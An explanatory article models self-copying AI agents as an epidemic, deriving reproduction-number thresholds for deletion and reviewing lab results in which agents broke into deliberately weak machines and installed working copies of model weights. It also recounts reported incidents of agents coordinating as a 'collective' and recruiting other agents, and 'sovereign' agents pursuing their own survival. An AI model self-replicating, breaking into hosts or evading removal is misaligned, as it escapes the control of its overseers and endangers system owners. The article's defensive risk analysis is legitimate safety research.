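# Epidemic models of self-copying AI agents and their deletion by humans

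## How AI copying is described as an epidemic

An epidemic model of AI copying represents running copies of an AI agent as infected people. Each new copy counts as a transmission, and each copy that humans delete counts as a recovery. Researchers use such models to study when a population of self-copying agents would grow and when human deletion would make it die out. For diseases, this depends on the reproduction number, R, the average number of people one infected person infects. A disease can spread when R is above 1 and fades when R is below 1. If AI agents have a similar number, defenders could in principle work out how fast they need to delete copies.

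### What an agent needs in order to copy itself

An AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a large file of numbers, called weights, produced by training. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers offer hosted models, keeping the weights secret and selling access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A model alone only turns an input into an output. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands, over many steps.

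A copy is a running agent that can set up further running agents. Making one requires a host, meaning a machine or account on which the agent can run, and a way to run the model from there, using either the weights and enough computing power or a paid connection to a hosted model. A weights file stored on a disk does not count as a copy, because it cannot set up other agents until a person or program starts it.

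Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, build the same condition into their definition of an AI population. They count active systems, not machines, processes or calls to a model. Copying the weights or moving a system to a new server increases the population only if it results in one more active system that can help to add others. They count a controller and its subagents (helper agents it gives work to) as one unit when they act as one system. Their definition is motivated partly by research on botnets (networks of hijacked computers under common control), which distinguishes compromised machines from those that have joined the network.

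Loose counting can make spread look much larger than it is. Suppose an agent starts 20 subagents on its own server and sends its weights to five other machines, and on one of those machines a new agent starts up that can do the same. Counting processes would give more than 20 new agents, and counting machines would give five. Under Crawley and Tanaka's rule, the population has grown from one to two.

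### Matching the vocabulary

The terms of epidemiology carry over roughly as follows.

| Epidemiology | AI copying |
| --- | --- |
| Infected individual | A running copy |
| Susceptible individual | A host on which a copy could run |
| Transmission | The setting up of a new working copy |
| Recovery or death (removal) | The loss of a copy through deletion, loss of access or failure |
| Immunity | A host whose owner has closed it to further copies |

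Epidemiologists often group recovery and death as "removal", since both stop a person from infecting others. Removal of an agent similarly combines different kinds of loss. Crawley and Tanaka's examples include detection and shutdown, but also agents that exhaust their computing budgets or lose access to resources, so a copy can disappear without any human having noticed it. Rohlf (2024) points out in the security essay *AI Replication* that an agent could always calculate exactly when its resources will run out, which no human can do.

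The comparison with an epidemic is weakest on immunity. A person who recovers from measles is immune, whereas a deleted copy no longer exists, so what matters is whether its machine can be infected again. Suppose copies are running on 100 machines and staff wipe 60 of them. If the staff also close whatever let the copies in, the copies have 60 fewer machines to spread to. If they only wipe the machines, copies can spread to all 60 again. The first case matches the SIR model (susceptible, infected, removed), in which people can't be infected a second time, and the second matches the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), in which they can. Copying on rented servers is probably closer to SIS, because a cloud company that closes one customer's account will rent the same hardware to the next customer.

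In a disease, the infected individual and the host are the same body, but an AI copy and the machine it runs on are separate. One server might run dozens of small agents, while one large model might need several machines. In ordinary speech, deleting a single copy and closing an account on which 50 copies run are both "a removal", but they have very different effects on the population.

The pool of hosts is also not fixed, unlike the population of a town. An agent with money could rent new hosts, so the pool's size depends on funds and the supply of hardware. Crawley and Tanaka leave scarcity out of their basic model, but note that the number of agents added per existing agent would have to vary with population size once computing power or credentials ran short.

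An AI agent copies itself in several stages, unlike a virus, which passes from one person to another through contact. The agent must find an opportunity, get access, obtain the model and the computing power, configure the new system and check that it works. If any stage fails, no new copy is made. The copying rate therefore depends on the agents' skill, which rises with each generation of models and may also rise when many agents share the work.

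### Weights, programs and behaviours

People use "self-replicating AI" for three processes that differ in what actually moves.

An AI agent can spread by putting a copy of its model's weights on each new machine. The 2026 essay *Personality Self-Replicators* estimates that a large weights file is about a terabyte, assuming 500 billion parameters at two bytes each. Sending that file would take a little over nine days on a home connection that uploads 10 megabits per second, and about 13 minutes on a data-centre link a thousand times faster. If the model is open-weight, the new host can download the file from a public site instead of receiving it from the old one. The new host still needs powerful graphics processors, which rules out most computers, but the copy no longer depends on the company that made the model. Laboratory agents can already copy themselves this way onto weakly defended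 machines, and their success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*.

An agent program can also spread while its model stays where it is. *Personality Self-Replicators* is mainly about this case, and its main example is OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for running agents. A set of text files distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another. The files total about 50 kilobytes, roughly a twenty-millionth of the terabyte above. In the essay's harmless illustration, a user named Alice asks her agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, the agent rents a server through her account, installs the public software, copies its text files across and starts the second agent. Both agents then send their requests to a model hosted elsewhere. Copying the files takes a fraction of a second, and the setup takes longer.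 Such an agent depends on a hosting service, a source of money and usually a model provider, and people can cut it off at any of these.

Small text files are also easy to change. An agent mutates when it adds a line to its own instructions, and two agents' files can merge or split in ways that organisms cannot. *Personality Self-Replicators* therefore predicts that selection will favour variants that survive and spread, within the limits set by the underlying model. Simple epidemic models give every copy the same rates, but rates measured on today's agents might not hold for their descendants a month later. The essay predicts that such agents will appear sooner than models that exfiltrate their own weights, and do much less harm.

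In behavioural contagion, the third process, an instruction or habit passes between agents that are already running, without creating a new agent. The best-known case comes from July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI*, successive generations of agents found shared infrastructure for communicating and described their joint effort as the "collective". Some agents refused to join. In epidemic terms, agents that took part were infected, agents that could read the messages were susceptible, and the refusals were a kind of resistance.

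Crawley and Tanaka count the recruitment of a running agent as an addition to the population, and they give this incident as their example. This is reasonable for modeling growth, since a recruited agent can help with the next attempt. But it hides a large difference in how hard agents are to delete. OpenAI had started the agents in its tests, so it could stop the test runs. When an agent sets up a copy on a stranger's machine, defenders have the harder job of finding the copy.

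### From plague to computer viruses to agents

The mathematics goes back to *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (1927), in which William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick modeled a population whose members move from susceptible to infected to removed. They compared one version of the result with plague deaths in Bombay. They found that an infection can start an epidemic only if the density of susceptible people is above a certain threshold. The epidemic then rises and ends while some people are still uninfected, because the infected meet too few susceptible people to keep it going.

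Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, at IBM, applied the approach to computer viruses. Their 1991 paper, *Directed-Graph Epidemiological Models of Computer Viruses*, modelled the epidemic on a network of machines that share programs. They concluded that an imperfect defence can still prevent widespread infection as long as the infection rate stays below a critical threshold. This is encouraging for containing AI copying, since it means that defenders do not have to catch everything. In 1993, in *Measuring and Modeling Computer Virus Prevalence*, they compared the theory with records of real incidents. Only a small fraction of the known viruses had appeared in practice. They attributed this partly to many viruses being below the threshold, and also to the habit of checking neighbouring machines whenever someone found an infected one.

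Internet worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine without a user's help, are an example of spread above the epidemic threshold. Rohlf recalls that early worms could reach a double-digit percentage of all internet hosts within hours. He attributes their later decline to changes including faster patching, better detection, a less uniform internet, and attackers who came to prefer stealth. Most of these changes reduced the number of susceptible hosts or sped up removal, so an epidemic model fits the decline fairly well.

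Rohlf also judged in 2024 that autonomous AI replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because no model could then break into other systems by itself. That reason no longer holds after the laboratory results of 2026, but his point that large models need particular hardware has held up better.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, made the comparison with disease explicit. In his example, a graphics processor costs one dollar an hour to rent. An agent that steadily earned one dollar an hour could pay for its own processor, and one that earned two could also pay for a copy. If the copies earned as much, the population would grow exponentially for a while. Segerie expected the number to level off at some point, but thought that at whatever level it settled, the result might resemble an endemic virus, which stays in a population year after year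 without exploding or vanishing. He worried that such a population could be very hard to eliminate, since a single surviving copy might start the spread again.

There are decent replies to this. Self-copying agents would operate at the margins of society while people constantly tried to shut them down, and they would have to keep pace with leading laboratories on a small fraction of the computing power. They would also compete for paid work with agents that companies run legally, which should push the price of that work down towards the cost of computing and leave little money for making copies. This economic reply seems strong against agents that pay for their computing, but much weaker against agents on stolen machines, which don't.

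The 2026 work turns these comparisons into models of AI agents. Crawley and Tanaka took their equations from ecology, using additions and losses in place of infections and recoveries, but they study the same balance. They call the result a toy theory and do not offer it as a precise forecast. They also say they are predicting a population takeoff before anyone has observed one.

### Copying outside tests

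As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a population of self-copying AI agents that sustains itself outside tests, but several projects have aimed at something like it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* gives a name to agents that buy their own computing, replicate, and may keep running after their operator loses interest or disappears. A platform called Conway launched in February 2026, and its developers claimed to have built AI that could pay for itself, reproduce and evolve without human intervention. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* describes a public code repository for agents that earn money and spawn "child" agents, in which lineages that create no value die out. Spore.fun, mentioned in the essay *Ode to Tunnel Vision*, is an experiment in which agents on a blockchain create further agents with little human oversight.

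Because of these projects, it would be too strong to say that self-sustaining copying has never happened. But a developer's claim that agents can support themselves is weak evidence that they do, and working code for making child agents shows only that one requirement has been met. None of this establishes that agents were added faster than they were lost once their creators stopped providing money and attention, which is what "self-sustaining" would have to mean.

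Most commentators writing in the autumn of 2026 thought the threshold had not yet been reached. AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and out of their own confinement, but Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes both from full escape, which he still called hypothetical on 9 October. Five days later Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI models are approaching the ability to replicate autonomously*, wrote that fully independent replication "remains unproven".

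The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, then published a report on what it calls sovereign agents, which pursue their own survival outside human control. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, a Romanian news story about the report, the lead author, Ben Hayum, distinguishes these from the "persistent" agents that attacked real organisations during the summer's tests. He noted that the agents available when Conway launched had limited abilities, but that agents have become considerably more capable since. Hermes (2026), in *Guilty On Two Counts*, a blog post in the voice of an AI, quotes the report's judgement that "if sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon."

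Two episodes from the same weeks are not clear counterexamples. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in late October that a malicious agent was recruiting other agents for a cryptocurrency-mining operation. This is a kind of spread in the wild, but it would be an epidemic only if the recruited agents went on to recruit others. If one agent does all the recruiting, the chain is only one step long. In November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, and the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligent AI was behind them. Investigators and the companies traced the outages to a router installation, a software bug and a network-capacity problem, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

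The lack of a confirmed case is better evidence against a large or destructive population than against a small and quiet one. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that the first difficulty is noticing such an agent, because one that does nothing flagrantly illegal looks to a hosting company like any other web application that sends requests to a model.

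## The threshold: copying rate against removal rate

Even a small population of copies that nobody has noticed grows or shrinks according to two rates. The copying rate, b, is the number of new working copies that each running copy makes per day. The removal rate, d, is the share of running copies that disappear per day, for whatever reason. A population of N copies gains bN copies a day and loses dN, so its rate of change is

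dN/dt = (b − d)N

Solving this gives N(t) = N(0)e^((b − d)t), where N(0) is the number of copies at the start. The population grows exponentially if b is larger than d and shrinks exponentially if b is smaller.

The reproduction number, R, is the number of new copies an average copy makes before it disappears. If a tenth of all copies disappear each day, the average copy runs for ten days, and at a removal rate of d per day it runs for 1/d days. A copy that makes b new copies a day therefore makes b/d in total, so R = b/d. R is above 1 exactly when b is above d, which is the same condition as before.

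Suppose each copy makes a new one every five days on average, so b is 0.2, and a tenth of copies disappear per day, so d is 0.1. The average copy then makes two copies before it is removed, so R is 2. The population grows at 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 per day, so it doubles every 6.9 days (ln 2 ÷ 0.1). A hundred copies would become about 2,000 in 30 days. If defenders raise d to 0.25, the average copy lasts only four days and R falls to 0.8. The population then halves every 13.9 days, and a hundred copies would fall to about 22 in 30 days.

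In this example, removing a quarter of the copies each day is enough to shrink their number, because they reproduce slowly. But going from a hundred copies to one would take about three months. If the defenders relaxed after the first month and d went back to 0.1, the remaining 22 copies would grow back to a hundred in 15 days.

### Why R does not give the speed

R determines whether a population grows, but not how fast. If the copying and removal rates are both ten times higher, R stays the same but the population grows or shrinks ten times as fast.

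| Copying rate b (per day) | Removal rate d (per day) | Mean lifetime | R | Population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 days | 2 | doubles every 6.9 days |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 4 days | 0.8 | halves every 13.9 days |
| 2 | 1 | 1 day | 2 | doubles every 16.6 hours |

Starting from 100 copies, the slow population with R = 2 grows to about 200 in a week, and the fast one grows to about 110,000.

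R does not measure the generation interval, the time between the start of a copy and the start of the copies it makes. An outside investigator who counts copies over several weeks can work out the growth rate, r, which equals b − d in the simple model. To get R from r, the investigator also needs some knowledge of the average generation interval and how much the intervals vary.

Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, worked out how the relationship between the growth rate r and the reproductive number R depends on the distribution of generation intervals. In the simplest epidemic model, where infected people transmit and recover at constant rates, R = 1 + rT, where T is the mean generation interval. If all intervals are the same length, R = e^(rT). They proved that this second formula gives the highest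 R compatible with a given growth rate and mean interval. When intervals vary, early transmissions speed up growth more than late ones slow it down, so a smaller R produces the same growth rate.

For copies growing at 0.1 per day with a mean interval of ten days, the first formula gives an R of 2, as before, and the second gives 2.7. A real agent might fall between these values, because it would need time to set itself up before it could copy itself. With an average of five days of setup and then five days of activity, Wallinga and Lipsitch's formula for an infection with a latent stage gives about 2.25. For the 1918 influenza pandemic, Wallinga and Lipsitch combined a growth rate of 0.20 per day in American cities with intervals averaging 2.85 days from a study of Japanese households. The simplest model gave an R of 1.57, the observed spread of intervals gave 1.73, and the upper bound was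 1.77. For hepatitis C, whose generations last around 20 years, the two formulas gave 2.9 and 6.8, so the choice of formula can more than double the estimate. The choice doesn't change which side of the threshold a population is on, though, because R is above 1 in any steadily growing population.

Speed also affects which defences work. Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, call R the strength of an epidemic and r its speed. They show that a measure that cuts all transmission by the same factor stops the spread once that factor reaches R, while a measure that takes infected people out of circulation at a constant extra rate stops it once that rate reaches r. In their HIV example, condoms are close to the first kind, and testing followed by treatment is closer to the second.

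For AI copies, the first kind of measure would make a fixed share of copying attempts fail. Blocking half of them brings both R = 2 populations in the table to the threshold. The second kind is extra deletion. An extra removal rate of 0.1 per day stops the slow population's growth, but it would only lengthen the fast population's doubling time from 16.6 hours to 18.5.

### The same threshold, seen from the agent's side

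The rate b hides a lot, since a low copying rate could mean that agents rarely succeed or that they succeed often and gain little each time. Crawley and Tanaka separate these possibilities in the first of their two models, in which agents act independently. Every copy makes one attempt to set up further copies, and an attempt takes τ (tau) days on average. It succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ (kappa) copies on average, and over the same τ days a fraction μ (mu) of the existing copies disappears. Each copy therefore brings in κq new ones per attempt, against a loss of μ, and the population grows only if

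q > μ/κ

This is the R = 1 threshold in different symbols. Dividing by the length of an attempt gives b = κq/τ and d = μ/τ, so R = κq/μ. The earlier example corresponds to attempts that take two days, succeed one time in five and add two copies when they succeed, while a fifth of all copies disappear in those two days. The critical success rate is 0.2/2 = 0.1. The agents succeed twice as often, so R is 2.

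Laboratory tests usually report something like q, the share of attempts that succeed. That is only one of the three numbers in the threshold, so it isn't enough to tell whether a population will grow. If an agent succeeds four times in five, the population still shrinks if each success adds one copy and nine-tenths of the copies disappear in the time an attempt takes. A population can grow with only one success in fifty tries if each success makes room for 20 copies and a third of all copies disappear in that time. If κ is no larger than μ, the population can't grow even if every attempt succeeds.

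The duration τ drops out of the threshold only if the fraction of copies lost per attempt, μ, stays the same as τ changes. If defenders instead delete a tenth of copies per day, an attempt that takes four days rather than two gives them twice as long to act. In the example, μ would rise from 0.2 to about 0.4 and R would fall from 2 to 1. Anything that slows agents down, such as a waiting period before a new customer can rent many processors, therefore lowers R as well as the speed of growth.

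The threshold does not depend on the size of the population. With q at 0.08 in the same example, 100 copies would gain 16 and lose 20 in two days, and 10,000 copies would gain 1,600 and lose 2,000, so both populations would shrink by 4 per cent. Crawley and Tanaka use this model as a baseline for their second one, in which agents cooperate and q rises with the number of agents, so population size matters.

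### What chance does to small populations

The equations so far describe averages, which work much better for thousands of copies than for three. *Survey on mathematical modeling of infectious disease dynamics* lists the early phase of an outbreak among the situations that call for models that include chance, because a few random events at that stage can decide whether the outbreak survives.

Take a single copy with b = 0.2 and d = 0.1. The next thing to happen is either that it makes a copy or that it disappears, and copying is twice as likely, so the chances are two-thirds and one-third. Let x be the probability that the copy and all its descendants eventually die out. If the copy disappears first, they have died out already. If it makes a copy first, there are two copies, and both lines have to die out, which has probability x². So

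x = 1/3 + (2/3)x²

The solutions are 1 and 0.5, and the smaller one is correct when R is above 1. In general, the smaller solution is d/b, or 1/R. The probability that the lines from all n starting copies die out is (d/b)^n. With R = 2, that is 0.5 for one copy and about 0.001 for ten. Defenders have much better odds closer to the threshold. With R = 1.1, ten copies die out by chance 39 per cent of the time, and 50 copies do so almost 1 per cent of the time.

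*Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2020) describes how epidemiologists use this formula in real outbreaks, for example to estimate the chance that Ebola would spread in Nigeria if it arrived there during the West African epidemic of 2014–2016. In the paper's simulations of outbreaks that began with one infected person among 1,000 and R = 2, almost every outbreak infected either 20 people or fewer, or between 700 and 860. If copies of an AI agent behaved in the same way, a few early extinctions would be poor evidence that R was below 1, because half of all single escapes would die out even at R = 2.

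Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi applied the same kind of model to Internet worms in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, and used it to build an automatic strategy meant to stop a worm in its early stages.

The formula (d/b)^n holds when copies appear one at a time, but an agent that gains access to a large account might start dozens at once. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and each success adds 40 copies, with attempts still taking two days and d still 0.1, R stays at 2. But a single starting copy now dies out about 96 per cent of the time instead of 50, because nearly every copy disappears before it has had any success. The threshold is still R = 1. As *Reproduction numbers for epidemic models with households and other social structures* explains, a line of infections has some chance of lasting forever if and only if R is above 1. But when growth comes in rare bursts, many escapes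 can fail before one grows explosively.

Below the threshold, extinction is certain, but how much copying happens first is uncertain. One copy makes R copies on average, these make R², and so on, so the expected total, counting the original, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* uses this result to compare two germs. A poorly adapted one with an R of 0.1 causes outbreaks of about 1.1 cases on average, and an almost adapted one with an R of 0.9 causes outbreaks of ten. The average total is five copies at R = 0.8 and a hundred at R = 0.99.

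Epidemiologists call such outbreaks stuttering chains. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* gives monkeypox and some bird flus as examples, which keep coming back because people catch them from animals. For self-copying agents, the people who launch them would be the source of new outbreaks. If someone launched one such agent a day with b = 0.2 and d = 0.25, each launch would lead to five copies on average, each running for four days, and about 20 copies would be running at any time. An observer might reasonably take this for a self-sustaining population, but it would vanish within months if the launches stopped.

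### Running out of hosts

A population with R above 1 can't grow forever, because every copy needs a host. Suppose a copy finds its next host by trying machines at random. If half of the machines already hold copies or have had the weakness fixed, it succeeds half as often. R at any moment is therefore its starting value multiplied by the share of hosts still open, and growth stops when that share falls to 1/R, where R is the starting value. To stop growth in advance, defenders have to close a share of 1 − 1/R, which is half of all hosts if R is 2, three-quarters if R is 4, and 94 per cent if R is 16.

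After growth stops, the outcome depends on whether copies can use a host again. Under SIR they can't, so the number of running copies falls to zero, and *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* notes that some hosts never become infected. Fewer hosts escape than the threshold suggests, because the copies running at the peak keep spreading during the decline. With R = 2, growth stops when half the hosts are used up, but the epidemic eventually reaches about 80 per cent, which agrees with the 700 to 860 people infected in Thompson and colleagues' simulations. Under SIS, copies can use a host again, and the population settles where additions balance removals, which happens when R times the open share equals 1. At R = 2, copies then occupy half of all hosts indefinitely.

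The best-documented test of these ideas on computers is Code Red, a worm that spread among Microsoft web servers on 19 July 2001. It tried Internet addresses at random, and *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) estimated that it needed more than 2,000 tries on average to find such a server. It still infected at least 350,000 machines in a day. An earlier model, in which infected machines stay infected forever, matched the first part of the day well. In that model, the worm had reached almost every vulnerable server online by 19:00. But the model couldn't explain why the worm's traffic fell over the next five hours.

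Zou and colleagues added two things to the model. One was congestion, since the worm's traffic overloaded some routers and slowed its own spread. The other was people, who cleaned infected machines and also patched machines that the worm hadn't reached yet. In their equations the number of infectious machines grows only while

βS > γ

where S is the number of hosts still open, β is the rate at which one infectious machine infects each open one, and γ is the rate of cleaning. This is b > d again, with b now equal to βS, so that it falls as hosts run out. On their version, the worm had reached only about 60 per cent of vulnerable servers by 19:00.

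The model's values imply that R was 16 at the start (0.8 divided by 0.05), and no realistic amount of patching would have brought it below 1 in a few hours. Much of the fall in R in the model came from congestion. By the model's formula, the copying rate falls to an eighth of its initial value once half of the servers are infectious, which would take R from 16 to 2 before counting any used or patched hosts. AI copies that ran quietly wouldn't clog the network, so congestion wouldn't slow their spread.

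The model fits the data well, but Zou and colleagues chose the parameters to produce that fit, and other settings might have produced a similar curve. The fit shows that human action and congestion together can explain the decline, but not how much each contributed. A separate measurement supports the role of human action, since more than 150,000 of the 350,000 infected machines had already gone quiet before midnight. At midnight the worm stopped spreading because its author had programmed it to, so nobody knows whether people would have eliminated it that week.

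The stronger evidence for closing hosts came two weeks later. The worm was due to start again on 1 August, and by then users had downloaded Microsoft's patch over a million times. The second outbreak did much less damage than the first, and the main difference was that fewer machines were still open to it.

Large AI models have far fewer potential hosts than a worm like Code Red would, because they need the graphics processors that Rohlf pointed to. This helps defenders, but other differences make agents harder to contain. Patching one weakness protects a host only against copies that rely on it, and an agent that can look for another weakness may still get in. Cloud companies also replenish the supply of potential hosts by adding new ones.

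Code Red spent nearly all its time searching for hosts, so closing half of them would have halved its copying rate. An agent may instead spend most of its time setting up each new copy, in which case closing hosts slows it less. Suppose an agent takes one day to find a host and four to set up the copy, so it makes one copy every five days. If d is 0.1, R is 2. Closing half of the hosts doubles the search to two days, but R falls only to about 1.7. To bring R down to 1, defenders would have to lengthen the search to six days, which means closing five-sixths of the hosts instead of half. For agents of this kind, the 1 − 1/R rule therefore gives only the minimum share of hosts to close.

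### Which assumptions the threshold needs

The formula R = b/d holds under weaker assumptions than the formulas for growth and extinction. If each copy replicates at a constant rate while it runs, R is the copying rate multiplied by the average lifetime, whether copies disappear at random ages or all at a similar age. The doubling time and the chance of extinction depend on how lifetimes are distributed, and so does the effect of a fixed delay before humans react.

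R predicts later growth or decline only if the rates stay constant, or at least change slowly. In July 2001, people became aware of Code Red over the course of a day, and both cleaning and patching sped up. Newer models could instead raise b. An R measured in one month describes that month, and it can cross 1 in either direction even if the number of copies stays the same.

It also matters whether all copies have the same rates, because an average can hide a growing minority. If 90 copies have an R of 0.5 and ten copies of a variant have an R of 1.5, and each produces only its own kind, the average R is 0.6. After two generations the total has fallen from 100 to 45, and defenders might think they were winning. But after six generations it is 115, and almost all of the copies are the variant. For mixed populations, R has to be calculated from a table that gives, for every pair of types, how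 many of the second type one copy of the first type produces. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses such a table for harmful behaviour passing between running agents, and defines R as the table's long-run growth factor per generation. In the example above, that factor is 1.5, the same as the variant's R. According to the paper, finite capacity and shared causes of failure can also shift the threshold, so researchers have to estimate R for each deployment and can't take it from a benchmark.

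Failures that remove many copies at once matter most when the population is small. The chance that ten copies all die out at R = 2 is 0.001 only if they disappear independently. If all ten instead run on one rented account, which the provider closes after ten days on average, and each copy sets up another elsewhere every five days, together they make two copies a day. The chance that the provider closes the account before any copy gets out is then 0.1/(0.1 + 2), or nearly 5 per cent, about 50 times the chance that ten independent copies die out. The chance that the whole population dies out is higher still, because a lone copy that gets out may also die. Agents are therefore easier to eliminate when they share an account than when they spread across many.

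Dependence between copies can also help the agents. The calculations above assume that a copy among 10,000 is no better at copying itself than a copy on its own. If copies share what they learn, b rises with the size of the population, and a removal rate that keeps a population of 100 from growing may be too low to do the same for one of 10,000.

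## How fast AI agents have copied themselves in tests

Laboratory tests of self-copying mostly measure q, the share of attempts that succeed. This share has risen steeply since 2023, but the percentages are not directly comparable because researchers did a different amount of the work for the agent in each test.

### Separate skills and whole copies

The earliest tests checked one skill at a time. In 2024 and early 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tested their models on sub-tasks of self-copying and reported that the models could complete only a few. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published *RepliBench*, a larger set of such tasks, for the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, test whether a model can obtain its weights, set itself up on new computers, obtain money or computing power, and keep running. The best of five leading models,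 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 families, or on nine when only the hardest versions of the tasks counted. The models could rent cloud servers and copy weights out of systems with simple protections, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that firms run on new customers and to set up agents that kept running reliably.

These scores give the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, which can be much higher than the chance that a single attempt does. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 6.7 per cent of the time scores 50 per cent. An agent outside a test could also try ten times, but each failure uses up part of its lifetime. An agent that gets through each of four stages half the time makes a complete copy in only about 6 per cent of attempts.

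UK AISI's figure for self-replication capability rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They told 32 AI systems to copy themselves, without explaining how, and gave each one ten tries. A try counted as a success only if the agent produced a separate running copy that answered queries and did not depend on the original. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10 per cent at 14 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights file) to 70 per cent at 123 billion. The team used mostly open-weight models so that the copies would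 not depend on a company's server.

Some of the 21 systems that never succeeded in ten tries may have been able to copy themselves. A system that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten tries in about one case in 18.

An earlier paper from Fudan reported higher rates from only two models. Llama 3.1 70B copied itself in 50 per cent of tries and Qwen2.5 72B in 90 per cent, according to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critical commentary. The models were relatively weak and the research had statistical gaps, according to the commentary.

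In the Fudan tests, the agents already had access to the target machine, so they didn't have to break into it. They had to install missing software, move the files and start the copy. The tests therefore most closely match the case of an agent that has already rented a server.

### Getting into the machine first

In tests by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a security research laboratory, an agent had to break into a machine, install a model there with the software that runs it, and check that the new copy worked. The agent received a single instruction and no human help after that. But the researchers told it which machine to attack, and they had built that machine with one deliberate weakness and no other defences.

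The tests covered four open-weight Qwen models, three of which succeeded in copying their own weights, and six hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Agents on hosted models can't reach their own weights, so they installed the largest Qwen model instead. The table gives each model's success rate, first excluding refusals and then counting them as failures.

| Model | Weights it installed | Working copies, without refusals | Working copies, all runs |
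| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
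| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The much-quoted rise from 6 to 81 per cent is between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out nine months later. With only 36 runs, the true rate for Opus 4.6 could plausibly be anywhere from 65 to 90 per cent, but the gap between the models is too large to be due to chance.

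Almost all of the improvement came in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 got into the target in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6 got in 35 times and produced 29 working copies. The older models mostly failed at transferring the weights or getting the model to run, which are ordinary software tasks. A more secure target would probably have stopped more attempts at the break-in, so these figures are weak evidence of how often agents can get into well-defended machines.

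Which rate to use depends on who launches the agents. An agent that refuses makes no copies, so the last column suits a population running on unmodified models. Someone spreading agents deliberately could pick a model that doesn't refuse, so the higher rate is a better guide in that case. Refusals also varied a lot between versions of the task. The largest Qwen model refused in 62 per cent of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78 per cent against the third.

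### Copies that go on to copy

R counts only copies that can copy again, so it matters whether a new copy works as well as its parent. Air and colleagues tested this by starting new runs from machines that an agent had set up. Among runs without refusals, the largest Qwen model succeeded 19 per cent of the time against the first target, 9 per cent after one earlier copy, and 6 per cent after two. The targets at each step had different weaknesses, so the fall may be due to harder targets, worse copies or both.

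In most of these runs the researchers' software started the new agent. When the parent had to start it, 2 of 32 runs with the largest Qwen model succeeded, and 1 of 16 with a smaller one, about 6 per cent in each case. An agent with that success rate needs 16 or 17 attempts on average to replace itself. Air and colleagues give 30 to 60 minutes for one replication, so at 45 minutes per attempt this takes about half a day. Even an agent that usually fails to copy itself could therefore pass the threshold if it survived longer than that and never ran out of weak targets.

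The team also ran one chain without containers (walled-off environments on a single server), using four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model copied itself from one machine to the next until it reached the fourth, exploiting a different weakness each time and starting each new agent itself. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers ended the experiment while the last copy was still working. The run shows that such chains are possible, but a single run isn't enough to estimate how often they would break.

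### The 13,000 copies

Palisade used these measurements to build a public simulator of how agents might spread if copying were as easy in the real world as in the tests. It uses the measured copying times and success rates, lets each copy make further copies, and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. In one simulated run, according to The Decoder, Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours.

The population grew from one copy to 13,000 in 13.7 doublings, or about one every 53 minutes. This is a growth rate of 0.79 per hour, and steady deletion stops such growth only if the removal rate is at least as high. The average copy would have to be deleted within about 1.3 hours of starting. Human staff who investigate each case before acting would struggle to work that fast, but automatic systems might manage it.

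A simple calculation gives nearly the same number. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and succeeds 81 per cent of the time, the population multiplies by 1.81 each round. Twelve hours allow 16 rounds, so one copy becomes about 13,300 (1.81^16).

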